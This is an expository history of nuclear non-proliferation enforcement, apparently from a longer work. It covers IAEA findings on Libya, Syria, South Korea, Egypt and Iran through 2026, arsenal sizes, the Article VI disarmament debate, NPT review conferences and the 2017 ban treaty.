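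Libya did not have a working enrichment plant, and much of its equipment was still in crates. The United States flew the most sensitive items out in January 2004. In March the Board found Libya in non-compliance, but it praised Libya's cooperation and reported the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The Council welcomed Libya's decision. The invasion of Iraq may have hastened Gaddafi's decision, but Libya had been trying for years to get economic sanctions lifted, and the seizure of the ship showed that its program had been discovered.

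The case later became an argument against disarming. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi, who was killed. North Korea's foreign ministry said during the bombing that Libya had been tricked into giving up its defences. Gaddafi was years from having a bomb, so keeping the equipment probably would not have saved him, but other governments could easily draw the same lesson as North Korea.

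Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept him under house arrest for five years but never let foreign investigators question him directly. Musharraf said Khan had acted without the government's approval, which is hard to reconcile with reports that Pakistani military aircraft carried some of the goods traded with North Korea.

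Pakistan was not a party to the treaty, so it had no treaty duty to stop the sales. In April 2004 the Security Council filled part of this gap with resolution 1540. The resolution requires every state, including those outside the treaty, to make it a crime for private groups to traffic in nuclear weapons and related materials, and to control exports of these items. Enforcement depends on each government's customs service.

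### Syria's reactor

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Deir el-Zour in eastern Syria. American officials later said it had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and well suited to making plutonium. Syria denied this, cleared away the ruins and put up a new building on the site. It let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli bombs, which the agency thought unlikely, and refused further access.

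The IAEA concluded in May 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor that Syria should have declared. In June the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council. Russia and China opposed action there, and the Council did nothing. By then the reactor had been gone for almost four years and Syria was sliding into civil war. The agency could have demanded a special inspection in the meantime but did not, perhaps because its last demand for one had helped push North Korea towards leaving the treaty.

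Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened the old sites. In 2025 the IAEA reported uranium particles in samples from a location linked to the reactor. Ynetnews' *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* reports that Syria told the agency about another site in a letter of 17 July 2026, and that inspectors found 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there. About 55 tonnes of it was in 8,808 fuel rods, according to the Turkish newspaper Dünya's *UAEA, Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı*. That is roughly as much fuel as the reactor at Yongbyon holds, which suggests that Syria had already made a full first load.

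Excavation at the bombed site also uncovered cooling equipment that was consistent with a reactor. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) says the IAEA confirmed that the reactor's design was similar to Yongbyon's and that Syria had made the fuel at its own plant. On 9 September 2026 the Board unanimously ended its finding of non-compliance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026). The uranium is staying in Syria under IAEA surveillance, despite objections from Israeli officials. The EU has urged Syria to adopt an Additional Protocol.

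The reactor had been under construction for several years without the IAEA's knowledge, and the fuel stayed hidden from inspectors for almost 19 years after the bombing. Later evidence supported the agency's original judgement, but the case could not be settled until the government changed.

### South Korea and Egypt

South Korea and Egypt also failed to declare nuclear experiments, but the Board did not find either in non-compliance. South Korea disclosed its work in August 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. Its scientists had separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s and had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. In Egypt, inspectors followed up on papers that the country's own nuclear scientists had published, and in early 2005 the agency reported years of undeclared work. Two other cases make useful comparisons:

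| Country | What it had not declared | Board's response |
|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1992 | About 0.1 g of plutonium, separated in 1985 | Reported to the Security Council for information |
| Libya, 2004 | Centrifuge programme and bomb drawings | Non-compliance finding, reported for information |
| South Korea, 2004 | About 0.7 g of plutonium; 0.2 g of uranium enriched to 10 per cent on average and up to 77 per cent | "Serious concern", but no finding |
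| Egypt, 2005 | Uranium compounds and metal, and small irradiation and reprocessing experiments | Discussed, but no finding |

The Board had technical reasons to be lenient. The quantities were tiny, both governments cooperated, neither had built a secret production plant, and the agency found no sign that the experiments had continued. Iraq, North Korea and Syria, by contrast, had concealed whole facilities and lied about them when asked.

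But the IAEA's Statute sets no minimum quantity. Under it, the Board "shall report" any non-compliance it finds, and governments had promised to declare all their nuclear material. Romania's case involved less plutonium than South Korea's, and a new Romanian government had asked for the inspection that uncovered it. Libya also cooperated. Small quantities and cooperation justified a mild response, but they do not explain why the Board made no finding of non-compliance against South Korea.

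Politics probably explains most of that difference. South Korea was a close American ally and lobbied hard, and the Board was arguing over Iran at the same meetings. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department at the time, later argued that the Board should have reported both countries, because its leniency made it easier for others to accuse it of applying the rules selectively. A finding for the record, like the one the Board had made about Libya, would have somewhat embarrassed South Korea but done it little other harm.

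The Additional Protocol had more effect on what happened next. Under the protocol, the agency was able to conclude in 2008 that all nuclear material in South Korea was in peaceful use. Egypt has not adopted it, so the agency can draw that conclusion only about the material Egypt has declared.

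## Iran, 2002–2026

The IAEA knew far more about Iran's nuclear plants than it had about Iraq's or Syria's. Iran openly made most of the uranium that now worries other governments, while inspectors watched, and the treaty sets no limit on how far a member may enrich uranium. But the dispute began on 14 August 2002, when an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was secretly building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. Inspectors who went to Natanz in February 2003 found a pilot enrichment plant and underground halls meant for about 50,000 centrifuges.

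An older rule still applied to Iran and allowed it to build Natanz without telling the IAEA until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But Iran had breached its obligations by failing to report that it had imported uranium from China in 1991, tested centrifuges with some of it, experimented with laser enrichment and separated a little plutonium. Inspectors also found specks of highly enriched uranium on centrifuge equipment. Iran said the specks had arrived on second-hand parts from the Khan network, and later tests largely supported this.

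### The finding of 2005 and the sanctions

By November 2003 Iran's breaches were well documented, but the IAEA's Board did not find Iran in non-compliance. The British, French and German foreign ministers had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol, and a referral to the Security Council might have wrecked the deal. Iran applied the protocol from December 2003 without ratifying it.

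The arrangement broke down in August 2005, when Iran resumed turning uranium ore concentrate into the gas that centrifuges use. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. The following February it reported Iran to the Security Council by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Russia and China voted in favour. Iran then stopped applying the protocol and went back to enriching uranium.

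Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council passed six resolutions telling Iran to suspend enrichment, four of which imposed sanctions. Iran expanded enrichment instead, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. In September 2009 the American, French and British leaders revealed another enrichment plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow. Iran said it had gone back to the 180-day rule in 2007 and so had not needed to declare the plant yet. The IAEA replied that a state could not drop the newer rule on its own.

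Most of the evidence of weapons work concerned the years up to 2003. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted a weapons programme in 2003. In December 2015 the IAEA assessed that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, but that it had not gone beyond studies and acquiring some relevant skills. The agency found no credible sign of such work after 2009.

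### Whether Article IV gives a right to enrich

The Council's orders raised a question that the negotiators had left open in 1968. Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to the research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in conformity with Articles I and II. Iran argues that "production" includes making one's own fuel. It points out that Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil enrich uranium as non-nuclear-weapon states. William Foster told the Senate in 1968 that enrichment under safeguards would not violate the treaty, which also helps Iran's case.

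American governments have answered that Article IV does not mention enrichment, and that a country which hid its nuclear work for 18 years cannot claim a right that depends on peaceful use. The first point is true but proves little, because a state may do what no treaty forbids. The second is weaker than it looks, because failing to report material breaks the safeguards agreement, which is different from manufacturing a bomb in breach of Article II, and the treaty has no provision stating that a violator forfeits its Article IV rights.

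Iran's freedom to enrich uranium still has limits. Other governments do not have to sell it centrifuges, and they can offer or withhold trade to persuade it not to enrich. The Security Council can also suspend this freedom, because under the UN Charter its binding decisions prevail over other treaties. While the Council's orders to stop enriching were in force, Iran had to obey them, regardless of what Article IV meant.

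### The 2015 deal

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The deal let Iran enrich uranium under tight limits, but did not settle whether Iran had a right to enrich. In return for the limits, the other parties lifted most nuclear-related sanctions. The table compares the main limits with the state of Iran's programme just before the strikes of June 2025.

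| Subject | Limit in the deal | Duration | Iran in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent | 15 years | Up to 60 per cent |
| Enriched uranium | About 203 kg (300 kg as gas) | 15 years | 9,874.9 kg |
| Centrifuges enriching at Natanz | 5,060 of the oldest type | 10 years | Many more, including faster types |
| Fordow | No enrichment | 15 years | Enriching to 60 per cent |
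| Centrifuge workshops | IAEA monitoring | 20 years | No access since February 2021 |

American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again.

Critics reasonably objected that the limits would expire. The main centrifuge limits would have begun to lapse in January 2026, and the cap on enrichment would have ended in 2031, leaving Iran free to build a large enrichment industry. Supporters replied that 15 years of limits were better than none.

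The deal also addressed the Security Council veto, which had weakened every earlier plan to punish violators. Under a procedure diplomats called "snapback", if one of the parties complained of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

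### From 3.67 to 60 per cent

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed them. It began enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February. In April it began enriching to 60 per cent, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

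Iran said that the deal allowed it to stop complying when others did. That explains why it enriched uranium beyond 3.67 per cent better than why it went to 60 per cent, a level for which it had no convincing civilian use. Enriching to 60 per cent did not breach Iran's safeguards agreement, however, and inspectors kept measuring the material, as the agreement requires.

The violation the Board eventually found concerned much older work. In 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse, and from 2019 inspectors found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. According to Newsday, Iran never gave the agency technically credible answers about where the uranium came from or where it was. In May 2025 the agency concluded that some of the sites had belonged to a secret nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s.

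On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failure to cooperate over these sites since 2019 was non-compliance. It also found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. Iran responded by announcing a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it the next day, 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. Inspectors have never seen the plant, and The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location.

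### What 440.9 kg amounts to

Israel attacked until 24 June, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, and ended the IAEA's monitoring of the uranium stockpile. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA's June report, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the IAEA estimated the rest from the plants' operating records.

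In the IAEA's significant quantities of 25 kg, that is enough for about ten bombs:

440.9 kg × 0.60 = about 265 kg of uranium-235

265 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 significant quantities

The real number of bombs could be lower, because enriching the stock to 90 per cent would leave some uranium-235 behind. If the leftover uranium were still 20 per cent uranium-235, the weapons uranium would hold about 227 kg of uranium-235, enough for nine bombs. The number could also be higher, because a skilled designer might need less than 25 kg per bomb.

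Raising Iran's uranium from 60 to 90 per cent would take roughly 1 per cent of the total enrichment work. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 993 are uranium-238. Enriching to 60 per cent removes about 988 of these, and reaching 90 per cent removes only about 4 more. A single group of about 170 of Iran's better centrifuges could probably finish the enrichment for one bomb in about a month, in a building much smaller than Natanz. The agency cannot rule out that such a building exists, because it lost the ability to monitor Iran's centrifuge production in February 2021.

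Iran also has a larger stock of about 6,000 kg of uranium enriched up to 5 per cent. It contains roughly 300 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than the 60 per cent material, but gets less attention because it would need far more enrichment for use in a weapon.

None of this shows that Iran has built a bomb or decided to build one. It would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the metal and fit it into a working device, and the strikes damaged the plants at Isfahan best suited to making the metal. American intelligence officials told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. But the stockpile is hard to explain except as preparation for a weapon or as a bargaining chip, and it had to some extent served as a bargaining chip. No other non-nuclear-weapon state party to the NPT has enriched uranium to 60 per cent.

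The gas may still be where Iran stored it. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In February 2026, satellite photographs showed regular traffic around a tunnel entrance at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the gas. The containers are small enough to move by lorry, and nobody outside Iran can say whether any have been removed.

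### The return of sanctions and the war of 2026

On 2 July 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In Cairo on 9 September, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, and the Iranian foreign minister agreed on how inspections would resume. By then Britain, France and Germany had started the snapback procedure to restore UN sanctions. The sanctions returned on 28 September, and Iran stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement. Russia and China joined Iran in calling the return of sanctions invalid. They argued that the Europeans had broken the 2015 nuclear deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes.

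Inspectors returned to Iran for a while. In November 2025, Grossi told the Board that his staff had inspected many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). They had not visited the bombed ones. The next day the Board asked for a full account of the uranium, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while under threat* (2026) describes the Bushehr power station as the only plant inspectors have visited since June 2025, but that is true only of the months since the second war began.

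American and Iranian officials held indirect talks in Geneva in February 2026, with Grossi advising on verification. On 28 February, two days after the second session, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Later strikes damaged a heavy-water plant near Arak, the entrance buildings at Natanz and a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor.

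The heaviest fighting ended in April. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which a final agreement would settle what happened to the enriched uranium, including by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to the text of the IAEA's November report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Inspectors then asked to visit a research reactor and a laboratory in Tehran, neither of which the 2025 strikes had damaged, but Iran did not let them in. It did admit them to Bushehr in June, September and October.

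### The referral of September 2026

On 9 September 2026, the day it closed Syria's case, the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but it voted to do so 15 months after finding Iran non-compliant. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, lists the occasions when the Board had put off reporting to give Iran more time.

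The referral to the Security Council is unlikely to have much effect, since Russia and China can veto new sanctions and the old ones have already been restored. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organization, called it "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Russia and China had supported a referral in 2006, when Iran's nuclear programme was smaller.

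The four Western governments hold that no state can suspend safeguards on its own, whatever has happened to it. Iran's agreement with the IAEA has no clause allowing suspension, and it requires Iran to report without delay if nuclear material may be missing. Speaking for the four, the British diplomat Farrey (2026) said in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* that the agency saw no technical or safety reason for keeping inspectors out.

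Iran replies that the attacks caused the problem. It told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said in November that holding Iran responsible would be blaming the victim, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran also notes that Israel attacked the day after the Board's finding in 2025, and that the 2026 war began the day after an IAEA report on activity near the bombed sites. Before the September vote, Russia and China joined Iran in saying that the agency "lacks a legal basis" even to report on Iran, according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*.

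That last claim goes too far, because the Board's duty to report a safeguards breach comes from the IAEA's own Statute. The duty stands even if the snapback was invalid and the Council's old resolutions have expired. Iran also argues that the agency closed the questions about its past in 2015. Grossi answered in October that the recent resolutions concern undeclared material his inspectors have been asking about since 2020.

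Iran's practical argument is better. The timing gives Iran a reason to fear how information given to the IAEA might be used, although it does not show that the agency helped plan the attacks, which must have taken far longer than a day to prepare. A report on the uranium's location would go to a Board on which the United States sits, and Trump was threatening to bomb a mountain site near Natanz. The American government has also offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work. These risks might justify delay and special precautions at the bombed plants, but they are a much weaker reason for closing the undamaged laboratories in Tehran to inspectors. The visits to Bushehr show that inspectors can work in Iran when its government wants them to.

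### Attacks on inspected plants

The NPT does not mention attacks on nuclear plants. IAEA members passed resolutions in 1985, when Iraq was bombing the unfinished reactor at Bushehr, and again in 1990. They declared that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter, international law and the agency's Statute. Grossi quoted this language on the first day of the 2025 strikes and said that nuclear facilities must never be attacked in any circumstances.

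Those resolutions do not bind states, and they cover facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes", a condition the Board had said it could not confirm. Israel and the United States claimed self-defence, arguing that Iran was close to a bomb. The Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and some lawyers extend that to an attack about to happen. Neither reading easily justifies attacking a country that, by the United States' own assessment that spring, had not decided to build the weapon.

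Before June 2025 inspectors were in Iran's plants almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The attacks greatly reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium, and Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair the plants. But because of the attacks, nobody could find the stockpile that inspectors had previously measured to the nearest kilogram. Other governments may also conclude that letting inspectors in does not protect them from attack, although secrecy did not save Syria's reactor from bombing in 2007 either.

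In his report of 13 November, Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran's declared material had been diverted. He was reporting a lack of evidence and did not claim that a diversion had taken place. Five days later he told the Board that the agency had been unable to track the enriched uranium for about 18 months, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports. The agency aims to detect a diversion of such material within one month. Grossi suggested that inspectors return in small steps, but Iran's deputy foreign minister had already said that they would not see the damaged plants until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met.

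### Calls to leave the treaty

On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, called for Iran to consider leaving the NPT. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said on 23 November that members had already drafted withdrawal bills and would pass one quickly once the state's leaders decided, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. The foreign ministry confirmed the debate but said Iran was still a party. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Законопроекты уже готовы* reports that Russia does not want Iran to leave.

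Iranian politicians have threatened to leave the treaty for two decades, often to gain leverage, and few of them have the power to make that decision. But Iran now has a better claim than North Korea had in 2003 that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests, because two countries have bombed plants that were under IAEA inspection. If Iran left, its safeguards agreement would lapse, and the IAEA would lose its main legal basis for inspecting the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Iran's duty to stop enriching would then depend on Security Council resolutions that Iran, Russia and China say are no longer in force.

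## The disarmament promise and the review conferences, 1970–2026

Many non-nuclear-weapon states say the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept their promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. No inspectors check whether they keep this promise, and no board can find them in breach of it. The parties mostly argue about the promise at the review conferences they hold every five years.

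### Warheads since 1968

The world had about 39,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature in 1968. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak at about 70,300 in 1986, 16 years after the treaty took effect. *Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Past and Present* (The Diplomat, 2013) gives a lower peak of almost 64,500. Much of the difference is probably due to retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, which some counts leave out. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (Brookings) estimates that the Soviet Union had 4,277 of them in 1986.

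The Soviet Union accounted for the growth, as its stockpile rose from fewer than 10,000 warheads in 1968 to 40,000 or more in 1986. The American stockpile had already peaked at 31,255 in 1967 and was down to 22,217 by late 1989, according to Pentagon figures in Hypertextbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads*. That decline is a poor measure of American restraint, because the United States was retiring old short-range weapons while fitting several warheads to each of its newer long-range missiles. The two governments' first agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but not of warheads, so both sides could keep adding warheads to the missiles they had.

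Arsenals shrank quickly as the Cold War ended. Treaties of 1987 and 1991 cut medium-range and long-range missiles, and in late 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each withdrew most of their short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues date the overwhelming share of the reduction to the 1990s. Article VI seems to deserve little credit for this, because it had been in force throughout the Soviet build-up, whereas the relationship between Moscow and Washington changed in the late 1980s.

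The nine nuclear-armed states had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI's summary of its annual survey. That is less than a third of the 1968 total, but the decline has slowed greatly. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) put the world total at a little over 17,000 in 2013. The total fell by about 2,000 a year between 1986 and 2013, and has fallen by about 400 a year since.

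| State | Warheads in 2013 | Warheads in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 8,500 | 5,420 |
| United States | 7,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 250 | 620 |
| France | 300 | 370, including about 80 retired |
| Britain | 225 | 225 |
| India | 90–110 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 100–120 | 170 |
| Israel | 80 | 90 |
| North Korea | No confirmed weapons | 60 |

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired years ago. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the number of usable warheads rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745. About 90 of the 130 are Russian, and they partly reflect a revised estimate rather than new weapons. But Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile in 2021, and in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in France's stockpile. Neither country now publishes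 the size of its arsenal.

China's arsenal is growing faster than any other. It has more than doubled since 2013, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. If China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will still have about a quarter as many usable warheads as either country. Chinese diplomats say that the countries with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary responsibility" to disarm first. That position was reasonable while China kept a small and stable force, but it does not justify a rapid build-up, because Article VI binds every party and does not let one wait for the others.

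New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and both countries stopped exchanging the data that let each check on the other. Moscow offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Washington did not take up the offer. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that the two largest arsenals have no agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years.

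### Whether Article VI requires results

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues write that the nuclear-armed states plan to keep large arsenals indefinitely, which conflicts with the "objective and spirit" of the NPT. Whether those states are violating the treaty's text depends on what its duty to negotiate requires.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, addressed this in July 1996. The General Assembly had asked it whether threatening or using nuclear weapons could ever be lawful, and the judges split evenly on that question. But they all agreed that states must negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations. The Court said this was an obligation "to achieve a precise result", which went beyond a duty to behave in a certain way.

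The nuclear powers reply that the opinion was advisory, that nobody had asked the Court about Article VI, and that the article requires only that they "pursue negotiations". Christopher Ford, an American official who set out this argument at length in 2007, added that no country can promise the success of talks that depend on other countries. The drafting history supports the nuclear powers on this point, since Washington and Moscow rejected a Romanian proposal in 1968 to include a promise to bring about disarmament.

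Non-nuclear states cite the parties' later agreements. At the 2000 review conference, the nuclear powers accepted an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals completely. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a later agreement between the parties can guide how a treaty is interpreted. The nuclear powers regard such conference documents as political commitments with no legal effect.

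The narrower reading fits the words of the article better, but the nuclear powers can still be faulted under it, because it requires them to negotiate in good faith and the five have never held joint talks on reducing their weapons. A refusal to talk is harder to defend under Article VI than a failure to agree. At the 2026 review conference, the United States said it had proposed arms control talks among several powers. China's representative answered that his country had "no interest" in them, and complained along with Russia that Washington had let New START lapse without a successor.

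The Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958, tried to get a binding ruling. In April 2014 it filed cases at the Court against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, so only those three cases went ahead. The case against Britain relied on Article VI. India and Pakistan had never joined the treaty, so the Marshall Islands argued that they had the same duty under customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states.

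In October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases without considering whether anyone had broken a duty to disarm. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because the three governments could not have known that it was accusing them of a breach. The judges divided 8 to 8 in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. In 2017 an American appeals court rejected a similar lawsuit against the United States, ruling that judges could not enforce Article VI. That year Britain also stopped accepting the International Court's jurisdiction over cases about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states agree to take part, which makes another such case against Britain very unlikely.

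### The price of a permanent treaty

Non-nuclear states had their best chance to bargain over disarmament in 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years ran out and the parties had to decide how long to extend it. The nuclear powers wanted it to be permanent. Some non-aligned countries preferred fixed periods, so that they could review progress on disarmament before each renewal.

Canada collected the signatures of more than 100 states in favour of permanent extension, which settled the result in advance. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, still wanted to avoid putting a large, unhappy minority on record, so he put together a package that the conference adopted without a vote on 11 May. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely, strengthened the review process, agreed on a list of principles and objectives, and adopted a resolution calling for a zone in the Middle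 East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Arab governments had insisted on the resolution because they did not want to be bound permanently while Israel stayed outside the treaty.

The principles promised a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, early talks on ending the production of fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals. China carried out a nuclear test three days after the conference closed, and France resumed testing that September.

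Governments finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 listed states ratify it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The promise has still had some effect, because none of the five nuclear-weapon states is known to have set off a nuclear explosion since 1996. But the United States accuses China of a secret test in 2020 and has threatened to resume its own testing. The talks on fissile material have produced no treaty.

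The Middle East zone has fared worse. The parties did not agree on a practical step until 2010, when they endorsed holding a conference on the zone in 2012. In late 2012, the United States announced that the conference would not take place. The UN has held yearly meetings on the zone since 2019, but Israel and the United States do not attend, and a zone without Israel would not achieve what Arab governments want.

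The extension took away most of the non-nuclear states' leverage, since the nuclear powers no longer needed anything from them. Fixed periods probably wouldn't have worked much better. The original 25-year limit had not restrained anyone during the Soviet build-up, and a country that threatened to let the treaty lapse would also have been threatening to release its own neighbours from their promises.

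### How the conferences reach agreement

By custom, review conferences decide by consensus, which means that a text passes if no state objects. The law does not require this. *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Potter and Bidgood, 2025) points out that the procedural rules adopted in 1975 allow votes on matters of substance. Non-nuclear states could easily outvote the nuclear powers, but they would gain little from a disarmament plan that those powers had voted against.

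The president of the conference writes successive drafts and tries to remove whatever a government cannot accept. On the last day he can formally put the text forward, which forces any remaining opponent to object in public. The results have been mixed:

| Year | Result | What the parties agreed, or what stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Final document | Agreed with national reservations attached |
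| 1980 | None | Dispute over disarmament and a test ban |
| 1985 | Final document | Recorded the disagreement over a test ban |
| 1990 | None | Dispute over a test ban |
| 1995 | Package of decisions | Permanent extension, but no agreed review |
| 2000 | Final document | Full review and 13 steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | None | Disputes over the agenda and earlier promises |
| 2010 | Action plan | 64 actions, with a review in the president's name only |
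| 2015 | None | Middle East zone |
| 2022 | None | Russian occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant |
| 2026 | None | Iran, among other disputes |

Only the 2000 conference agreed on both a review of the past five years and a plan for the future, according to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The other successes depended on leaving something out or recording a disagreement. The 1985 document noted that some states considered a test ban a priority while others did not, and one scholar called the result a "bogus consensus".

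Governments have also often failed to do what they agreed to. The 13 steps agreed in 2000 called for the test-ban treaty to enter into force soon and for the United States and Russia to preserve their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002, and several nuclear powers had disowned the steps by the 2005 conference. The 2010 action plan reaffirmed the steps, but this had little effect.

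In 2015 the final draft would have required the UN Secretary-General to call a conference on the Middle East zone by March 2016, even if the states of the region had not agreed on its terms. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected this. A dispute over the interests of Israel, which is not a party to the treaty, blocked the adoption of a document that most members were ready to accept.

### The ban treaty of 2017

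By then many non-nuclear states were already looking for a way to pursue disarmament without the nuclear powers. The 2010 document had expressed concern about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear war, and Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on these consequences in 2013 and 2014. Austria ended the last conference with a pledge to "fill the legal gap" in the rules on nuclear weapons, which more than 100 governments later supported. Its backers argued that Article VI obliged all parties to work for disarmament, and that states without nuclear weapons could begin before the states that had them.

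They took the idea to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiations. On 7 July 2017 the negotiating conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. The treaty forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to have another country's nuclear weapons on their territory. It took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties.

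None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the talks on the ban or has joined it. The United States, Britain and France said on the day of its adoption that they never would, arguing that it ignored the reasons why countries rely on nuclear deterrence. They also feared that it would compete with the NPT. So far it has not, since every NPT member that joined the ban has stayed in the NPT. The ban has not removed any warheads, because it binds only countries that had already renounced nuclear weapons. For most of them, the only new restriction is on accepting other countries' nuclear weapons, which few would have done anyway.

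### The conferences of 2022 and 2026

The pandemic delayed the tenth conference from 2020 to August 2022, six months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russian troops were occupying the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, and Russia alone blocked the final document over its references to the plant.

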